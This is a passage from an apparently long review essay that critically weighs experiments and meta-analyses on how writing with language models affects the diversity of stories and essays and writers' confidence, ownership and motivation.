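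The result is also somewhat less certain than its p-value below 0.001 suggests, because each story's score depends on all the other stories in its group, whereas an ordinary regression treats the scores as independent. Nathanael Jo and Manish Raghavan discuss this problem in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* and use a method that accounts for it.

To find out why the stories converged, Doshi and Hauser compared them with GPT-4's ideas. As a baseline, they matched each unaided story with a random idea on the same setting that its writer had not seen, and the average similarity was 82.85. Among writers who had asked for an idea, similarity to that idea was about 5% higher in both groups with GPT-4. Doshi and Hauser attribute this to *anchoring*, in which the first suggestion a person sees keeps their later ideas close to it. For writers who had asked for several ideas,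 the comparison used only the first. The figure for the five-idea group may therefore be too low, because someone who rejected the first idea and followed the third would appear hardly anchored.

GPT-4's ideas must have been similar to one another, because anchoring alone would not make the stories alike. If GPT-4 had given each writer a completely different plot, the writers could have stayed close to those plots and still produced stories as varied as before.

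### Is it a social dilemma?

Doshi and Hauser liken their result to a *social dilemma*, in which each person gains by doing something but everyone loses if they all do it. In overfishing, the usual example, each crew earns more by catching more, until there are too few fish for any of them. In fiction, writers would each use GPT-4 to get better ratings, and together they would reduce the variety that readers enjoy.

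Writers gained from AI assistance on average, but those who did well on the word test had almost nothing to gain and so no reason to use it. The writers who did gain couldn't tell that their stories had improved. Doshi and Hauser recognize this, and say the incentive to use AI depends on writers finding out that readers prefer the assisted stories. Writers might learn this from sales or an editor, but not from rereading their own stories.

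The evidence for a shared loss is weaker. The stories became more alike, but the researchers didn't ask readers whether the similarity bothered them. Each reader saw six stories drawn at random from the three groups. About two thirds of all the stories came from people who could use GPT-4, and readers still rated those stories as more novel. An experimenter could test for a dilemma by giving some readers only assisted stories and others only unaided ones, then asking how much they enjoyed the whole set.

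Writing may also differ from fishing in who is harmed. If plots from GPT-4 became common, readers would tire of them and rate them as less novel, which would give writers a reason to look elsewhere for ideas. Doshi and Hauser warn of a "downward spiral", but the process might equally correct itself, and one round of stories can't show which would happen. Their data do support the more modest claim that a writer who takes the model's idea gets a slightly better story and does not see that other writers are getting similar ones.

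### Essays with two kinds of model

A writer given a plot by GPT-4 still has to put it into words, whereas autocomplete adds the model's own words to the text. Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, studied this more direct kind of help with 38 people who had experience of writing or copyediting. The participants wrote essays of about 300 words on questions such as what students should learn at school. In each session, a person wrote three essays on different topics, one alone and one with each of two models, in random order. This produced 300 essays, ten for each topic in each of the three conditions.

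The first model was GPT-3, a *base model*, which has only learned to continue text. The other was InstructGPT, a version that OpenAI had trained further on people's judgements of its answers. This training makes a model more helpful, but it also tends to make the model favour fewer continuations. ChatGPT and its successors have had similar training.

When a writer pressed a key, the model offered five ways to continue the essay. Writers had to request suggestions at least five times per essay but could reject them all. They used both models in much the same way, accepting one about 70% of the time, and each model supplied about a third of the text.

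To compare the essays' arguments and not just their wording, Padmakumar and He had GPT-3.5 summarize each essay in about seven key points. They then measured how much these points overlapped between essays on the same topic, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.1536 for essays people wrote alone, 0.1578 with GPT-3 and 0.1660 with InstructGPT. The difference between GPT-3 and writing alone could be due to chance. InstructGPT raised the overlap by 8%, which was statistically significant. The effect varied by topic, however, and InstructGPT had the highest median on only seven of the ten topics.

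Repeated phrases show the same pattern. In the unaided essays, 0.9% of five-word sequences repeated an earlier one, compared with 2.3% in the essays written with InstructGPT. The most common repetitions in the unaided essays were often stock phrases such as "but on the other hand". With InstructGPT, they more often contained words from the question, such as "on animal welfare when humans", which appeared 12 times.

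Because the software recorded every keystroke, Padmakumar and He could separate the writers' words from the model's. The five suggestions InstructGPT offered at a time were much more alike than GPT-3's, with an average overlap of 0.20 against 0.11. The phrases people typed themselves were as varied with a model as without one, so the convergence came mainly from text InstructGPT supplied.

The evidence for that conclusion is stronger for phrases than for arguments. The writers' own key points were equally varied with the two models, but Padmakumar and He could not fairly compare them with the key points of unaided essays, because the model had written some of the points in the assisted ones. Both models could therefore have changed people's arguments to the same extent without the analysis detecting it. Doshi and Hauser's writers typed every word themselves and still wrote stories closer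 to GPT-4's plots, so a model can influence content without supplying the text.

The GPT-3 result is a counterexample to the idea that any shared model must make writing uniform. But in *Evidence Against LLM Homogenization in Creative Writing*, Ghods, Liu and colleagues point out that ten essays per topic is a small sample. They also cite later work in which text written by base models alone was less varied than human writing, but more varied than text from models with further training.

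### Ten personas instead of one prompt

Wan and Kalman think the stories in Doshi and Hauser's experiment were similar because every writer's idea came from the same short request. They sent GPT-4 the original request 30 times, asking for a story set on another planet. The plots had an average similarity of 90.99, and the researchers could see the resemblance before they measured it.

Wan and Kalman then had a model invent ten *personas*, character descriptions with different cultural backgrounds, interests, styles of thinking and other traits. GPT-4o wrote 30 plots as each persona. Plots by different personas had an average similarity of 82.93, compared with 87.41 for plots by the same persona. The most distinctive persona was Carlos, a comedy lover from the Caribbean, whose plots involved inflatable balloon animals and a hotel that drifts off into space. The least distinctive was Elena,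 an entrepreneurial North American. Wan and Kalman suggest that her background is closer to what is common in the models' training data.

In the main experiment, 97 people wrote eight-sentence stories alone or with the option of using one or up to five plots from this pool. Stories from the groups offered plots were slightly less similar on average than the unaided ones, by 0.49 points with one plot and 0.36 with up to five, but neither difference was statistically significant.

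A study this small could easily miss a modest effect. The published p-values imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly −1.4 to 0.4 for one plot and −1.3 to 0.6 for five. But Doshi and Hauser's increases of 0.87 and 0.72 lie outside these ranges, so the two studies' results seem to differ by more than chance.

Wan and Kalman also report that one plot made stories *more* varied than writing alone did. This result comes from a model of all pairs of stories. When they first averaged the similarities for each story, a more cautious approach, the differences between the groups were no longer significant (p = 0.10).

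The personas may not fully explain the greater diversity. None of Wan and Kalman's participants received plots from the original prompt, so the comparison is between experiments that different teams ran at different times with different models. The analysis also covers only diversity. Readers might have liked stories based on Carlos's plots less than those based on GPT-4's standard ones, in which case the personas would have added variety but reduced the gain in ratings. The method also requires someone to assign the personas. A novelist working alone can ask ChatGPT for an unusual plot, but can't know whether many other writers have asked for the same kind.

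### Giving the model half the story

Ghods and colleagues propose that models write similar stories because of a "cold-start problem", meaning that they begin from nearly nothing, while people begin from different life experiences. They tested the models without people using them as an aid. In one comparison, models wrote stories for Reddit writing prompts that several people had already answered. The models' stories were more alike than the people's. In another, models were given the first half of each of 100 separate short stories from Reddit and wrote the rest. Their endings were about as varied as the human ones, and providing only the first 30% of each story worked about as well.

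However, these tests differ in more than the amount of context. All the stories for a prompt share a premise in the first test, but every story in the second has its own characters and setting, so a model could produce varied endings just by continuing each story faithfully. The paper began as a class project, and a note on its first page warns that the results reveal more about flaws in similarity measures than about homogenization. One of those measures, which counts clusters of key points, produced very different results depending on its settings.

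Padmakumar and He's experiment is a better test of whether context is enough to keep writers who use a model from producing similar work, and its results suggest that it is not. InstructGPT was continuing essays that people had already begun, and the essays still became more alike. Context may still be enough for longer work, since half a novel gives the model far more to work with than two paragraphs on a set topic.

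### Paying for originality

Doshi and Hauser paid no bonus for a good or unusual story. In an April 2026 paper, Jo and Raghavan argue that people with no reason to stand out may accept whatever the model suggests first. They tested this with two tasks and a newer model, GPT-5 mini, which participants who had access could use as they liked. In the first study, 200 people wrote stories of 250 to 350 words. In the second, 400 people wrote pitches of 100 to 125 words for a digital camera. Jo and Raghavan randomly assigned whether each participant had the model and whether the bonus was for originality or for technical quality.

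Most people with access to the model asked it for at least one complete draft (91% in the story task and 83% in the pitch task). The model's first drafts were very similar, and many of the stories opened with "I woke up in". People then rewrote the drafts or asked for changes, and ended up with much more varied texts. On average across the embedding measures, the first drafts were 43% more similar to one another than the final versions.

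Even after all this editing, the assisted texts were more alike than the unaided ones, significantly so in 19 of 28 tests with embeddings. Participants in the story task had planned for up to five minutes without the model, so shared plots from a chatbot can't fully explain the similarity. By the end, assisted and unaided stories showed almost no difference on measures of shared wording, but they still differed on the embedding measures. People had changed the sentences more than the style or narrative structure.

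Rewarding originality partly offset the model's tendency to make texts more alike. Among people who wrote pitches with the model, those offered a bonus for originality wrote more varied texts than those offered one for quality, on six of seven embedding measures. For stories, the difference was in the same direction but not significant, perhaps because the study was half the size. Both groups' texts were less varied than those of people writing without the model. Competition may account for part of the difference between the bonus groups, because only the most original participants could win the originality bonus, while anyone whose work was good enough could earn the quality bonus.

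People offered the originality bonus still consulted the model but used less of its text. In the story task, people who kept little of the model's text wrote stories about as varied as those of people without the model, while those who kept a lot wrote much more similar ones. This fits Padmakumar and He's finding that convergence came from the model's own words. However, participants chose how much to keep, so they may have differed in other ways. People with more experience of AI tended to keep more of the model's text.

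The texts were more original but scored somewhat lower on technical quality. A publisher looking for surprising stories might accept that more readily than a shop that needs a camera's features described correctly.

### A person as the partner

All the studies so far compare people who have a model with people who have no help, but a writer who wants ideas can also ask a friend. Researchers at Penn State compared 68 pairs of people with 72 people who each worked with an AI chatbot, and described the results in an interview by McAuliffe (2026) in *Q&A*. Participants took turns with their partner inventing unusual uses for everyday objects, such as a brick or a fork, and telling a story.

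The human pairs came up with about 10 uses for each object, and the people with AI came up with about 12. The AI's ideas were about 13 words long, compared with three for the humans'. Ideas from people with AI initially scored higher for originality, but that advantage disappeared once the researchers adjusted for length. Scoring programs can give wordy ideas higher originality scores, so studies that don't adjust for length may overstate what a model adds.

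Human pairs produced more varied ideas, and the gap widened as they went on. It remained when the researchers left out the partner's contributions. In Padmakumar and He's study of essays, by contrast, the phrases people wrote themselves did not change. One difference is that the Penn State participants had to respond to their partner's idea at every turn. Clin Lai, one of the researchers, suggests that people may also have been less engaged when working with AI.

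The detailed results in the interview are about uses for objects, so they are only indirect evidence about stories. Two people also have two sets of memories to draw on and together spend twice as much time. Working with another person is still the right comparison for a writer choosing between a colleague and a chatbot, and it is less favorable to the chatbot than a comparison with working alone.

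### What the pooled estimates combine

A meta-analysis averages the results of many experiments, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Three recent meta-analyses cover creative work with AI. The table shows their effects in standard deviations. Positive numbers in the last column mean that people's work became more alike.

| | Comparisons | Gain in creativity | Loss of diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
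| Holzner and colleagues, on creativity | 21 | 0.27 | – |
| Holzner and colleagues, on diversity | 6 | – | 0.86 |
| *Uneven Gains* | 141 | 0.54 | – |
| De Rooij and Biskjaer | 61 | – | 0.33 |

Holzner and colleagues' overall figure for creativity, a gain of 0.27, pools 21 comparisons. By a count of their list of studies, seven of these involve creative writing, including two from Doshi and Hauser. For creative writing alone, the pooled gain is 0.05 (95% confidence interval −0.41 to 0.51), which is compatible with a useful benefit, no benefit or some harm. Doshi and Hauser's gains are therefore more favourable than the average for writing, and the overall figure comes more from tasks such as thinking up products.

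Six more of the 21 comparisons come from a 2024 paper by Byung Cheol Lee and Jaeyeon Chung. They asked people to think of a gift, design a toy or find a new use for a household item, with GPT-3.5, a web search or no help. Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues (2025) checked the paper for the Institute for Replication in *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity"*. Using the original data, they reproduced the reported creativity gains of 0.32 to 1.88 SD and found only two small coding errors and a misprint. They needed Lee and Chung's code to do this because Lee and Chung had not documented every data-cleaning step.

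This kind of check confirms the calculations but doesn't test whether new participants would behave the same way. Prochazka and colleagues also added a test of their own and found that, in one experiment, people who spent longer on their answer with ChatGPT did not get higher creativity ratings. They conclude that human effort added nothing to what ChatGPT supplied. But time is a poor measure of effort, since some people may have been slow because they were distracted or because ChatGPT's first idea was bad.

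Lee and Chung's data also show the trade-off between quality and variety. Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch reanalysed the data, which included a task to invent a toy from a brick and a fan. According to the Mack Institute's *New in Nature*, 94% of the ideas from people with ChatGPT shared concepts with other ideas. Penn Today reports that the ideas from people without it were all unique.

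*Uneven Gains of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Creativity Enhancement* pools 44 studies and finds a gain in creativity twice as large as Holzner and colleagues'. Both estimates are imprecise, and their confidence intervals overlap (0.27 to 0.81 and 0.02 to 0.53), so they don't contradict each other. The larger estimate may be inflated, because the analysis found signs that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. Non-experts gained more than experts, as in Holzner and colleagues' analysis. The abstract does not count writing tasks separately.

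The estimates for diversity are harder to reconcile. De Rooij and Biskjaer pooled 19 studies in *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (2026), and the conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), puts the average effect at 0.334 SD. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a typical assisted piece would be more similar to other pieces than about 63% of unaided ones are. Holzner and colleagues' estimate of 0.86 SD would raise that figure to about 81%.

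Much of the gap probably comes from the small number of comparisons behind the higher figure. Its confidence interval runs from 0.40 to 1.33, and leaving out one extreme result brings it down to 0.66. The six comparisons are also an odd mixture:

- Two are Doshi and Hauser's groups with one and up to five ideas.
- One comes from a paper on short stories by humans and by language models. Judging by its title and its place in the list, it compares people with models and not assisted with unassisted writers. A model writing alone would be expected to show less variety than people who use one.
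- Two come from an experiment by Chen and Chan that Holzner and colleagues file under business ideas. Wan and Kalman describe the task as writing advertisements, and say that similarity rose by 60% when the model drafted the text and by 32% when it reviewed people's own drafts.
- One concerns research proposals.

By Holzner and colleagues' labels, three of the six involve writing, or five if advertisements count, though one of those may not belong.

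De Rooij and Biskjaer covered a wider range of tasks. Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, describes four groups: open-ended tests such as uses for a paperclip, idea generation for a defined problem, writing, and visual art. The effect was strongest for idea generation and showed no clear differences among the other three, so including more of those three would lower the average. Some of the studies also compared published essays or artworks from before and after AI tools became common. Only some of the later authors would have used these tools, which would also shrink the effect. Dolan does not give the number of writing tasks.

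Doshi and Hauser's result is more direct evidence about stories than either average. It is around half a standard deviation, between the two averages, but it comes from GPT-4 answering one fixed request. Wan and Kalman's result suggests that the figure could be near zero with more varied ideas.

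## Experiments on confidence, ownership and motivation

Doshi and Hauser's writers did not notice that ideas from GPT-4 had improved their stories, so writers and readers can judge assisted work differently. Experiments on how writers feel about such work seem to disagree, most clearly about confidence. Li and colleagues (2024) found that people who had used ChatGPT were more confident about future writing tasks, but Park and colleagues (2026) found that people lost confidence while writing an essay with GPT-4.1.

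### Confidence with the tool and without it

Li and colleagues asked participants who had used ChatGPT how confident they were about doing future tasks the same way, with the tool, while Park and colleagues asked about confidence without it.

The hospital press officer could easily give both kinds of answer. Suppose she rates her confidence in writing press releases at 3 out of 5 before she tries ChatGPT. Afterwards, she rates her confidence at 4 when writing with its help but only 2 when writing alone, because its draft was more fluent than hers.

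The example also shows a weakness in Li and colleagues' measure. At the start, they asked people how confident they were in six kinds of writing, from stories to business reports, which most people would probably take to mean writing alone. The question still meant this at the end for participants who had written alone, but its meaning had changed for those who had used ChatGPT, so their ratings could rise even if their opinion of their own ability stayed the same. The "confidence boost" in the results is therefore best read as how much better people expect to manage with ChatGPT than without it.

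### Choosing between two job offers

Li and colleagues mainly wanted to know how much people would pay for a model's help. Their participants, all in the United States, first saw the topic of a text of 200 to 250 words, either an argumentative essay, for example on taxing junk food, or a story built around a prompt, such as someone saying "Let's go for a walk". They then watched a two-minute video about the tool and chose between two job offers. One paid $3 for writing alone. The other paid a random amount between $1.50 and $4.50 for writing with ChatGPT, which would only edit for 183 people and would write the first draft for 196.

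To turn these choices into a price, the researchers fitted a curve of roughly this form:

share choosing ChatGPT = Φ(a + b × d)

Here d is the extra pay for the ChatGPT job, which is negative when that job pays less. a and b come from the participants' choices, and Φ is the S-shaped curve that turns any number into a share between 0 and 1, with Φ(0) = 0.5. Half the people choose ChatGPT when d = −a/b. For drafting help, this value of d was −$0.85, so half would have chosen to write with ChatGPT for $2.15 over writing alone for $3. For editing help, it was only −$0.10.

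The fee would be 28% lower with a ChatGPT draft, but people who finish sooner can use the time saved to earn money elsewhere. Li and colleagues estimated that an average participant would take 13.7 minutes alone and 11.3 minutes with a draft, so hourly pay would fall by only 13%, from $13.12 to $11.41.

Less confident writers would forgo $0.68 for drafting help with an essay, compared with $0.17 for confident writers. Confident story writers would have wanted an extra $0.36 to accept editing help. People who knew ChatGPT well valued its essay drafts at $0.29, compared with $0.80 for people who did not, which suggests that some of the value reflected high hopes for a new tool.

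The study randomly assigned both the pay and the type of help offered, so the type of help caused the difference between $0.85 and $0.10. People found the ChatGPT job more attractive when it came with a draft. However, they made their choices before using the tool, so these amounts measure what they expected from it.

The other results compare people who used ChatGPT with people who wrote alone. A dash in the table means no statistically significant difference.

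| | Essay, editing help | Essay, drafting help | Story, editing help | Story, drafting help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay given up for the help | $0.17 | $0.45 | $0.06 | $1.24 |
| Writing time | – | shorter | – | – |
| Mental load | lower | lower | – | – |
| Grammar and spelling mistakes | fewer | fewer | fewer | fewer |
| Enjoyment | – | lower | – | – |
| Ownership | – | lower | – | lower |
| Confidence in future essays | higher | – | – | higher |
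| Confidence in future stories | higher | higher | – | – |
| Taking responsibility for misinformation | – | lower | – | lower |
| Variety between writers | – | lower | – | lower |

Participants paid the most for help with drafting, which accounted for nearly all the drawbacks. Li and colleagues think participants may have cared mainly about saving time, since they were writing for a small fee and had little to lose if the text was poor. That is plausible for essays, which took less time with drafting help, but participants paid the most for help with stories, even though it didn't save them time.

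Participants who had used a ChatGPT draft for an essay became more confident about stories but not clearly about essays. Those who had used one for a story became more confident about essays but not about stories. Li and colleagues suggest that participants had seen ChatGPT's limits on the task they had just done but still expected it to do well on others. They may be right, but a significant change for one task and a non-significant change for the other don't show that the two changes differ.

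After writing an essay from ChatGPT's draft, participants said they would be less willing to take the blame if someone criticized the text for misinformation, invasion of privacy or discrimination. There was no clear difference for plagiarism. If office workers feel the same way, their reluctance matters more than it did in the experiment, because the press officer's hospital will hold her responsible for a wrong date even if ChatGPT drafted the sentence.

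Li and colleagues measured variety by using embeddings to calculate each text's distance from all the others on its topic and from its nearest neighbour. Both distances fell with drafting help, but neither fell clearly with editing help. This is consistent with Padmakumar and He's finding that essays become more alike mainly through the words the model supplies.

However, the comparisons below the table's first row are not randomized, because participants chose whether to use ChatGPT. Someone who accepts $2 to avoid writing alone may be in a hurry or dislike writing, and might have finished quickly and felt little pride even without ChatGPT. The analysis does not adjust for being in a hurry, and the analysis of variety makes no adjustments at all. A cleaner test would compare everyone offered drafting help with everyone offered editing help, whichever job they took, because those two groups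 were randomly assigned. The effects would look smaller, though, because many people in both groups wrote alone.

### Confidence during a session

Park and colleagues' 302 participants were native English speakers who had used an LLM in the past month. They had up to 30 minutes to write at least 300 words on a question from an American exam for school students, with GPT-4.1 in a chat window beside the text. Before each new request, they rated their trust in the model and their confidence from 1 to 7. They made 4.67 requests on average, though one person made 25.

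On average, confidence fell by 0.115 points with each exchange, or a little over half a point over five exchanges, while trust rose by 0.111 points per exchange. Park and colleagues counted a change only if it reached two points. By that standard, 57% of people stayed stable, 28% ended lower, 11% dropped and then recovered, and 4% ended higher.

The scale explains part of the imbalance between falls and rises. The average starting rating in the three largest groups was about 6 out of 7, and a rating of 6 cannot rise by two points. The same limit applies to trust, where everyone whose rating rose by two points had started at 5 or lower. Very high first ratings also tend to be lower the second time, because a few of them were high by chance.

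People whose confidence fell used a larger share of their requests to ask GPT-4.1 to edit their text directly than people whose confidence was stable did. They also more often went straight from asking for a draft to asking for an edit, or from one edit request to the next. People whose confidence recovered asked for feedback more often than those whose confidence fell, for example by pasting in their draft and asking the model to assess it.

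Essays by people whose confidence fell contained more of GPT-4.1's wording and ideas in their final form than essays by people whose confidence stayed stable. Feelings of ownership were strongest among people with stable confidence, weaker among those whose confidence recovered, and weakest among those whose confidence fell.

Park and colleagues suggest that people who hand over their revisions get few chances to see their own skill at work, while the model keeps producing polished text for them to compare themselves with. Self-doubt could equally lead writers to ask for direct edits. Knowing little about a topic could also cause both the doubt and the request. Because participants chose what to ask for, the data can't separate these explanations. An experiment could separate them by randomly assigning each participant a model that only edits or one that only comments.

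Other experiments raise doubts about the role of comparison. Reich and Teeny (2025), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?*, showed people creative work that they believed came from AI or from another person. According to PsyPost, in tests with jokes, poems, art and stories, people felt more capable when they thought the work was by AI. This doesn't refute Park and colleagues' explanation, because looking at a poem by an AI is different from watching a model solve the task one is struggling with. AI work might also still lower confidence compared with seeing nobody's work, since Reich and Teeny compared it with work by a person.

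The larger problem is that Park and colleagues had no group that wrote unaided. Essays often get harder to write once the easy points are on the page, so people writing alone might have lost just as much confidence. The wording of the questions may also have contributed to the fall, because the first was about academic writing in general and the later ones were about this particular essay, which some people may have found harder than usual. Also, 19% of participants said the repeated ratings distracted them or made them think more about their choices. The study is good evidence that participants' confidence in writing without the tool fell during these sessions, but not that GPT-4.1 caused the fall.

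The pilot study *Exploring the Effects of Generative AI Assistance on Writing Self-Efficacy* included a group without AI, but it had only two people. The estimated advantage of full AI help over no AI was 1.23 SD (95% confidence interval −0.60 to 3.07), so the data are consistent with anything from a moderate loss of confidence to a very large gain.

### Enjoying the task and feeling skilled

Unlike Park and colleagues, Noy and Zhang had a randomly chosen control group, so they could measure the causal effect of access to ChatGPT. After each workplace task, participants rated from 1 to 10 how much they had enjoyed it and how skilled or effective they had felt while doing it. Access to ChatGPT raised enjoyment by 0.40 SD in the working paper and by 0.5 SD in the later version.

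ChatGPT had a weaker effect on how skilled participants felt, at 0.20 SD (p = 0.060) in the working paper. The 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to about 0.4 SD, so the result is compatible with either no benefit or a moderate one. The main text of the later version does not include an estimate of this effect.

The question was also about the task people had just finished, most of them with ChatGPT's help, so the answers are closer to a measure of confidence with the tool than without it. Someone who pasted in a good press release after ten minutes could fairly say they had been effective and still doubt they could write one as good alone.

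The increase in enjoyment may have come partly from trying something new. Most people in the ChatGPT group had never used it before, and many commented that they had enjoyed discovering it. Access to ChatGPT also made people more worried and more excited about AI's effects on their occupation, but these changes had disappeared two weeks later.

Li and colleagues found the opposite for essays, which people enjoyed less when ChatGPT wrote the first draft. Noy and Zhang's result is better evidence of cause and effect, but it comes from different tasks. Few people would enjoy writing a delicate email about a restructuring, whereas arguing for one's own opinion can be fun. Noy and Zhang's participants could also use ChatGPT however they liked, while Li and colleagues' drafting mode started from ChatGPT's text.

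People's confidence with a tool also depends on which ability they are asked about. Faiella, Zielińska and Karwowski (2025), in *Am I Still Creative?*, asked 273 people about their creativity in general and when using AI. Participants were notably more confident in their general creativity. A writer may therefore expect to finish a story more easily with ChatGPT but feel less creative while writing it. The study surveyed beliefs, so it doesn't show how using AI affects those beliefs. PsyPost reports that people with more practice using AI for creative work rated their creativity with it more highly, but those who felt uncreative with AI may have stopped using it.

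### Leading the work or approving it

In several experiments, all the writers use AI but their roles differ. McGuire and colleagues compared people who wrote a poem with an AI and people who edited a poem written by the AI. (Here the person edits the AI's text, which differs from what earlier sections call editing assistance.) According to a summary in *The influence of generative artificial intelligence on creative cognition of design students*, belief in one's own creative ability averaged 4.62 among the co-writers and 3.74 among the editors. Experts also rated the co-written poems as more creative, with an average score of 14.70, compared with 12.53 for the edited poems.

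According to the summary, the higher confidence also led to more creative poems. This causal claim is harder to establish than the two differences themselves. The experimenters controlled what people did with the AI, but not how confident they felt, and people may have felt more confident because they could see that their poems were turning out well.

Hosanagar and Ahn randomly assigned students to three ways of writing a story with ChatGPT 3.5. They asked students whether they felt confident of achieving their writing goals "with this process", which was in effect a question about confidence with the tool. Students who could only accept or reject ChatGPT's work were less confident, less satisfied and found the process less flexible than students who supplied the idea and outline or shared every step. The accept-or-reject group's average flexibility rating fell from 5.10 out of 7 when they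 wrote alone to 4.31 with ChatGPT. However, when Hosanagar and Ahn took each student's first-day rating into account, the groups' ratings changed by amounts similar enough for the differences to be due to chance.

The students also wrote short reflections, which a language model sorted by theme. Those who had only approved ChatGPT's work expressed less pride in their stories, and one described feeling "super removed from the content of the story". Because the researchers tested ten themes, they used a strict significance threshold of 0.005, which the difference in pride narrowly missed (p = 0.0052). These students also expressed a weaker sense of partnership with the AI, and that difference did meet the threshold. The approval condition was stricter than most real use, because students were told not to contribute any ideas. Few people who wanted a story of their own would work that way, though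 someone answering routine emails might.

*Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* (Tkacik, 2026) reports a similar result from a study of about 270 professionals in human resources, communications and management, who did writing tasks with and without AI. People who copied the AI's responses reported almost 20% less ownership and 10% less meaning in the work. People who used AI to develop their own ideas scored about the same as when they worked without it. This difference can be attributed to how people used AI only if the researchers, not the participants, decided who would copy and who would collaborate.

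*Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (Pavlick, 2026) surveyed people about two recent tasks they had done with AI, one that felt like their own and one that did not. Participants tended to feel that work was theirs when they had led it, gone back and forth with the AI or rewritten its output, but not when they had only approved its suggestions. Some felt strong ownership of things they could not have made without AI, because the vision was theirs. Feelings of ownership therefore depend on more than the share of words a person typed. These are people's own explanations of tasks they chose themselves, so they are more useful for suggesting what to test than for establishing causes.

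### Satisfied with an essay in another voice

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini, to use however they wished, and the other 45 wrote alone. Twenty-eight of the 55 had the model write less than 40% of their text, including 12 who refused to let it write any. The remaining 27 were heavy users.

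Compared with people who wrote alone, heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice. Yet they were about as satisfied with their essays and reported struggling about as much to write them. Light users gave ratings similar to those of people who wrote alone on every question.

The reported test statistics allow a rough estimate of the size of these differences:

effect size ≈ t × √(1/45 + 1/27) ≈ 0.243 × t

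Converted from t values to standard deviations, the differences show heavy users about 1.4 SD lower on voice (t = 5.80) and 0.5 SD lower on creativity (t = 2.11). By the same formula, a difference in satisfaction would have been significant only if it were nearly half an SD or larger, so heavy users described as "equally satisfied" may still have been modestly less satisfied.

The experiment assigned access at random, but participants chose how heavily to use the model, and people who care little about their voice may be more likely to let a model write for them. If heavy users were simply people who never feel that their essays sound like them, the light users would be those who usually do, and they should have rated their essays as more personal than the control group did. The light users' ratings were similar to the control group's, so self-selection probably doesn't explain such a large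 difference in voice, though this is a rough check with only 28 light users.

The randomized comparison is between all 55 people with access and the 45 without. If light users scored the same as the control group, access lowered the rating for voice by about 0.7 SD (1.4 × 27/55) and the rating for creativity by about 0.25 SD. In a study of 100 people, a difference of 0.25 SD could easily arise by chance, but one of 0.7 SD is unlikely to, so the causal evidence is fairly good for voice and weak for creativity.

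Heavy users' essays were also more likely to stay neutral on whether money brings happiness. The share that another language model judged neutral was 69% higher than in the control group. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that these essays fail to convey what the writers really think. Their case is weaker because they did not compare each essay with an opinion the writer had stated beforehand, and some writers may have found the model's balanced answer convincing.

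Editing help seems safer for a writer's voice, and in Li and colleagues' experiment it had no clear effect on ownership. Abdulhai and colleagues had three models revise 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars, following comments that an expert had written for each student. But even when asked for minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and increased adjectives by 40% to 87%. One student argued that America was not ready for these cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the conclusion, so the sentence contradicted itself.

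No writer took part in that test, and the student might well have spotted and rejected the mistake. Li and colleagues' participants saw the polished text next to their own and decided what to keep, which may be why they still felt the essays were theirs.

### Remembering work made with AI

Psychologists at the University of Essex studied creative work of all kinds. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Helped You Make It* (2026), Jessica Carson and two colleagues asked 651 people from the UK and the US to recall two things they had made, one alone and one with a model such as ChatGPT or Claude. Participants rated each from 1 to 7 on the statement "It contains love". The average was 5.60 for solo work and 3.92 for work made with AI.

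People also remembered the AI-assisted work as less authentic and less enjoyable to make, and reported more disgust, guilt and shame about it. According to SmarterArticles, love accounted for roughly 55% of the difference in authenticity, while effort, uniqueness, quality and value did not explain it.

This difference is striking, but it can't show that AI removed anything, because people chose which work to make with AI. Someone may write a wedding speech alone and ask ChatGPT for a newsletter, and the speech would contain more love than the newsletter even if they had written both alone. The 55% has a similar problem. Love and authenticity are both warm feelings about the same remembered object, so the ratings would rise and fall together whether or not one caused the other. To test for an effect, the researchers would need to ask people for two pieces of the same kind, such as two birthday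 poems, and randomly choose which one they write with AI.

### Going back to writing alone

People who write with a model at work still have to do some tasks without it. In *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used four online experiments with 3,562 people in total to study the switch from working with a model to working alone. The tasks included writing a Facebook post, an email and a performance review. According to Fortune (2025), some people used ChatGPT for the first task and did the second alone, while others did both alone.

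ChatGPT improved the first piece of work, but the improvement did not carry over to the second. When people went back to working alone, their *intrinsic motivation*, the wish to do a task for its own sake, fell by 11% and their boredom rose by 20%, according to Fortune. They also felt more in control.

A second writing task may bore anyone, so a percentage change in motivation within the ChatGPT group is not enough to show that ChatGPT caused it. The causal evidence comes from comparing that change with the change among people who worked without ChatGPT throughout.

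In the American Association for Physician Leadership's *Research*, Wu and colleagues explain that AI can take over the demanding parts of a task, which are often the interesting ones. They also say that working with AI reduces people's sense of control, and that feeling in control supports motivation. But losing control is an unlikely reason for the later drop in motivation, since people in their study regained a sense of control just as their motivation fell. A contrast between the two tasks seems more likely. If writing with ChatGPT is quick and pleasant, as Noy and Zhang's participants found, doing the next task without it may feel slow.

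Wu and colleagues warn of harm to workers' "long-term psychological experiences", but they measured each person's change only from one task to the next. The boredom might wear off after an hour, or it might grow in people who switch back and forth every day.

The study of professionals that Tkacik describes found a similar letdown. When people who had copied the AI's responses went back to writing without it, their satisfaction with the outcome fell by 21%. This does not necessarily mean they were discouraged, since the AI's text may have been better than their own and they may have judged the difference accurately.

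## Student studies: better texts and writing skill

Students write essays mainly to get better at writing and thinking. The essay itself usually has one reader, who already knows the subject, whereas a press release is useful even if its author learns nothing from writing it. How well students can later write and think without the model therefore matters more than the quality of the assisted essay, and only an unassisted test measures that ability.

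### Grades for work done with ChatGPT

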